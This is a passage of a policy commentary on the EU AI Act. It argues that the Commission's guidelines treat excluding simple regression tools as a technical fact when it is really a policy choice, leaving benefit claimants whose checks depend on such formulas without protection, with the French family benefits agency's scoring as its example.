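The Commission had reasons to draw a line between AI and simpler traditional software. The Act's explanatory text says there should be one, and without it, any office that fitted a trend line to its postal costs would have to study the Act. A regression with two inputs is also easy to inspect, so the office can see from the formula that moving house counts for more than an irregular income, and can tell the claimant.

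However, the Act already spares harmless tools in another way. Its duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, so most AI systems trigger none, as the Commission points out. A wide definition would therefore put very little burden on the office with the trend line. The claimants who lose protection under the broad reading are those whose benefits depend on a simple formula. For example, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, published code in 2023 showing that France's family benefits agency had used logistic regression to choose whom to check. Low income and unemployment were among the factors that raised a family's score.

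The age of a method is also a poor test. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and the last step of a language model, which turns numbers into a probability for each token, is logistic regression extended to many options. The test for simple predictors, which is whether a basic statistical rule could perform as well, has a different flaw. Read literally, it would exclude a large neural network from the Act just because the network predicts no better than an average.

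The guidelines, like the Hamburg paper, combine a factual mistake with a legal choice. The mistake is to call regression an optimisation method. Excluding simple statistical tools is a policy choice, defensible for a price forecast but hard to justify for a system that delays people's benefits. The Commission could have said that it wanted to exempt simple tools, and readers could then have debated which ones should qualify. Instead, it presented the choice as a fact about what regression can do, which left officials to look for the answer in the mathematics. That doesn't settle the question, because a fitted regression and a small neural network both derive their rule from data.

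The guidelines are not binding, the Commission can revise them, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. A benefits office that adopted the broad reading could therefore find out years later that it had needed an impact assessment. Doing the assessment anyway would be safer, and it shouldn't take long for a formula with two inputs.
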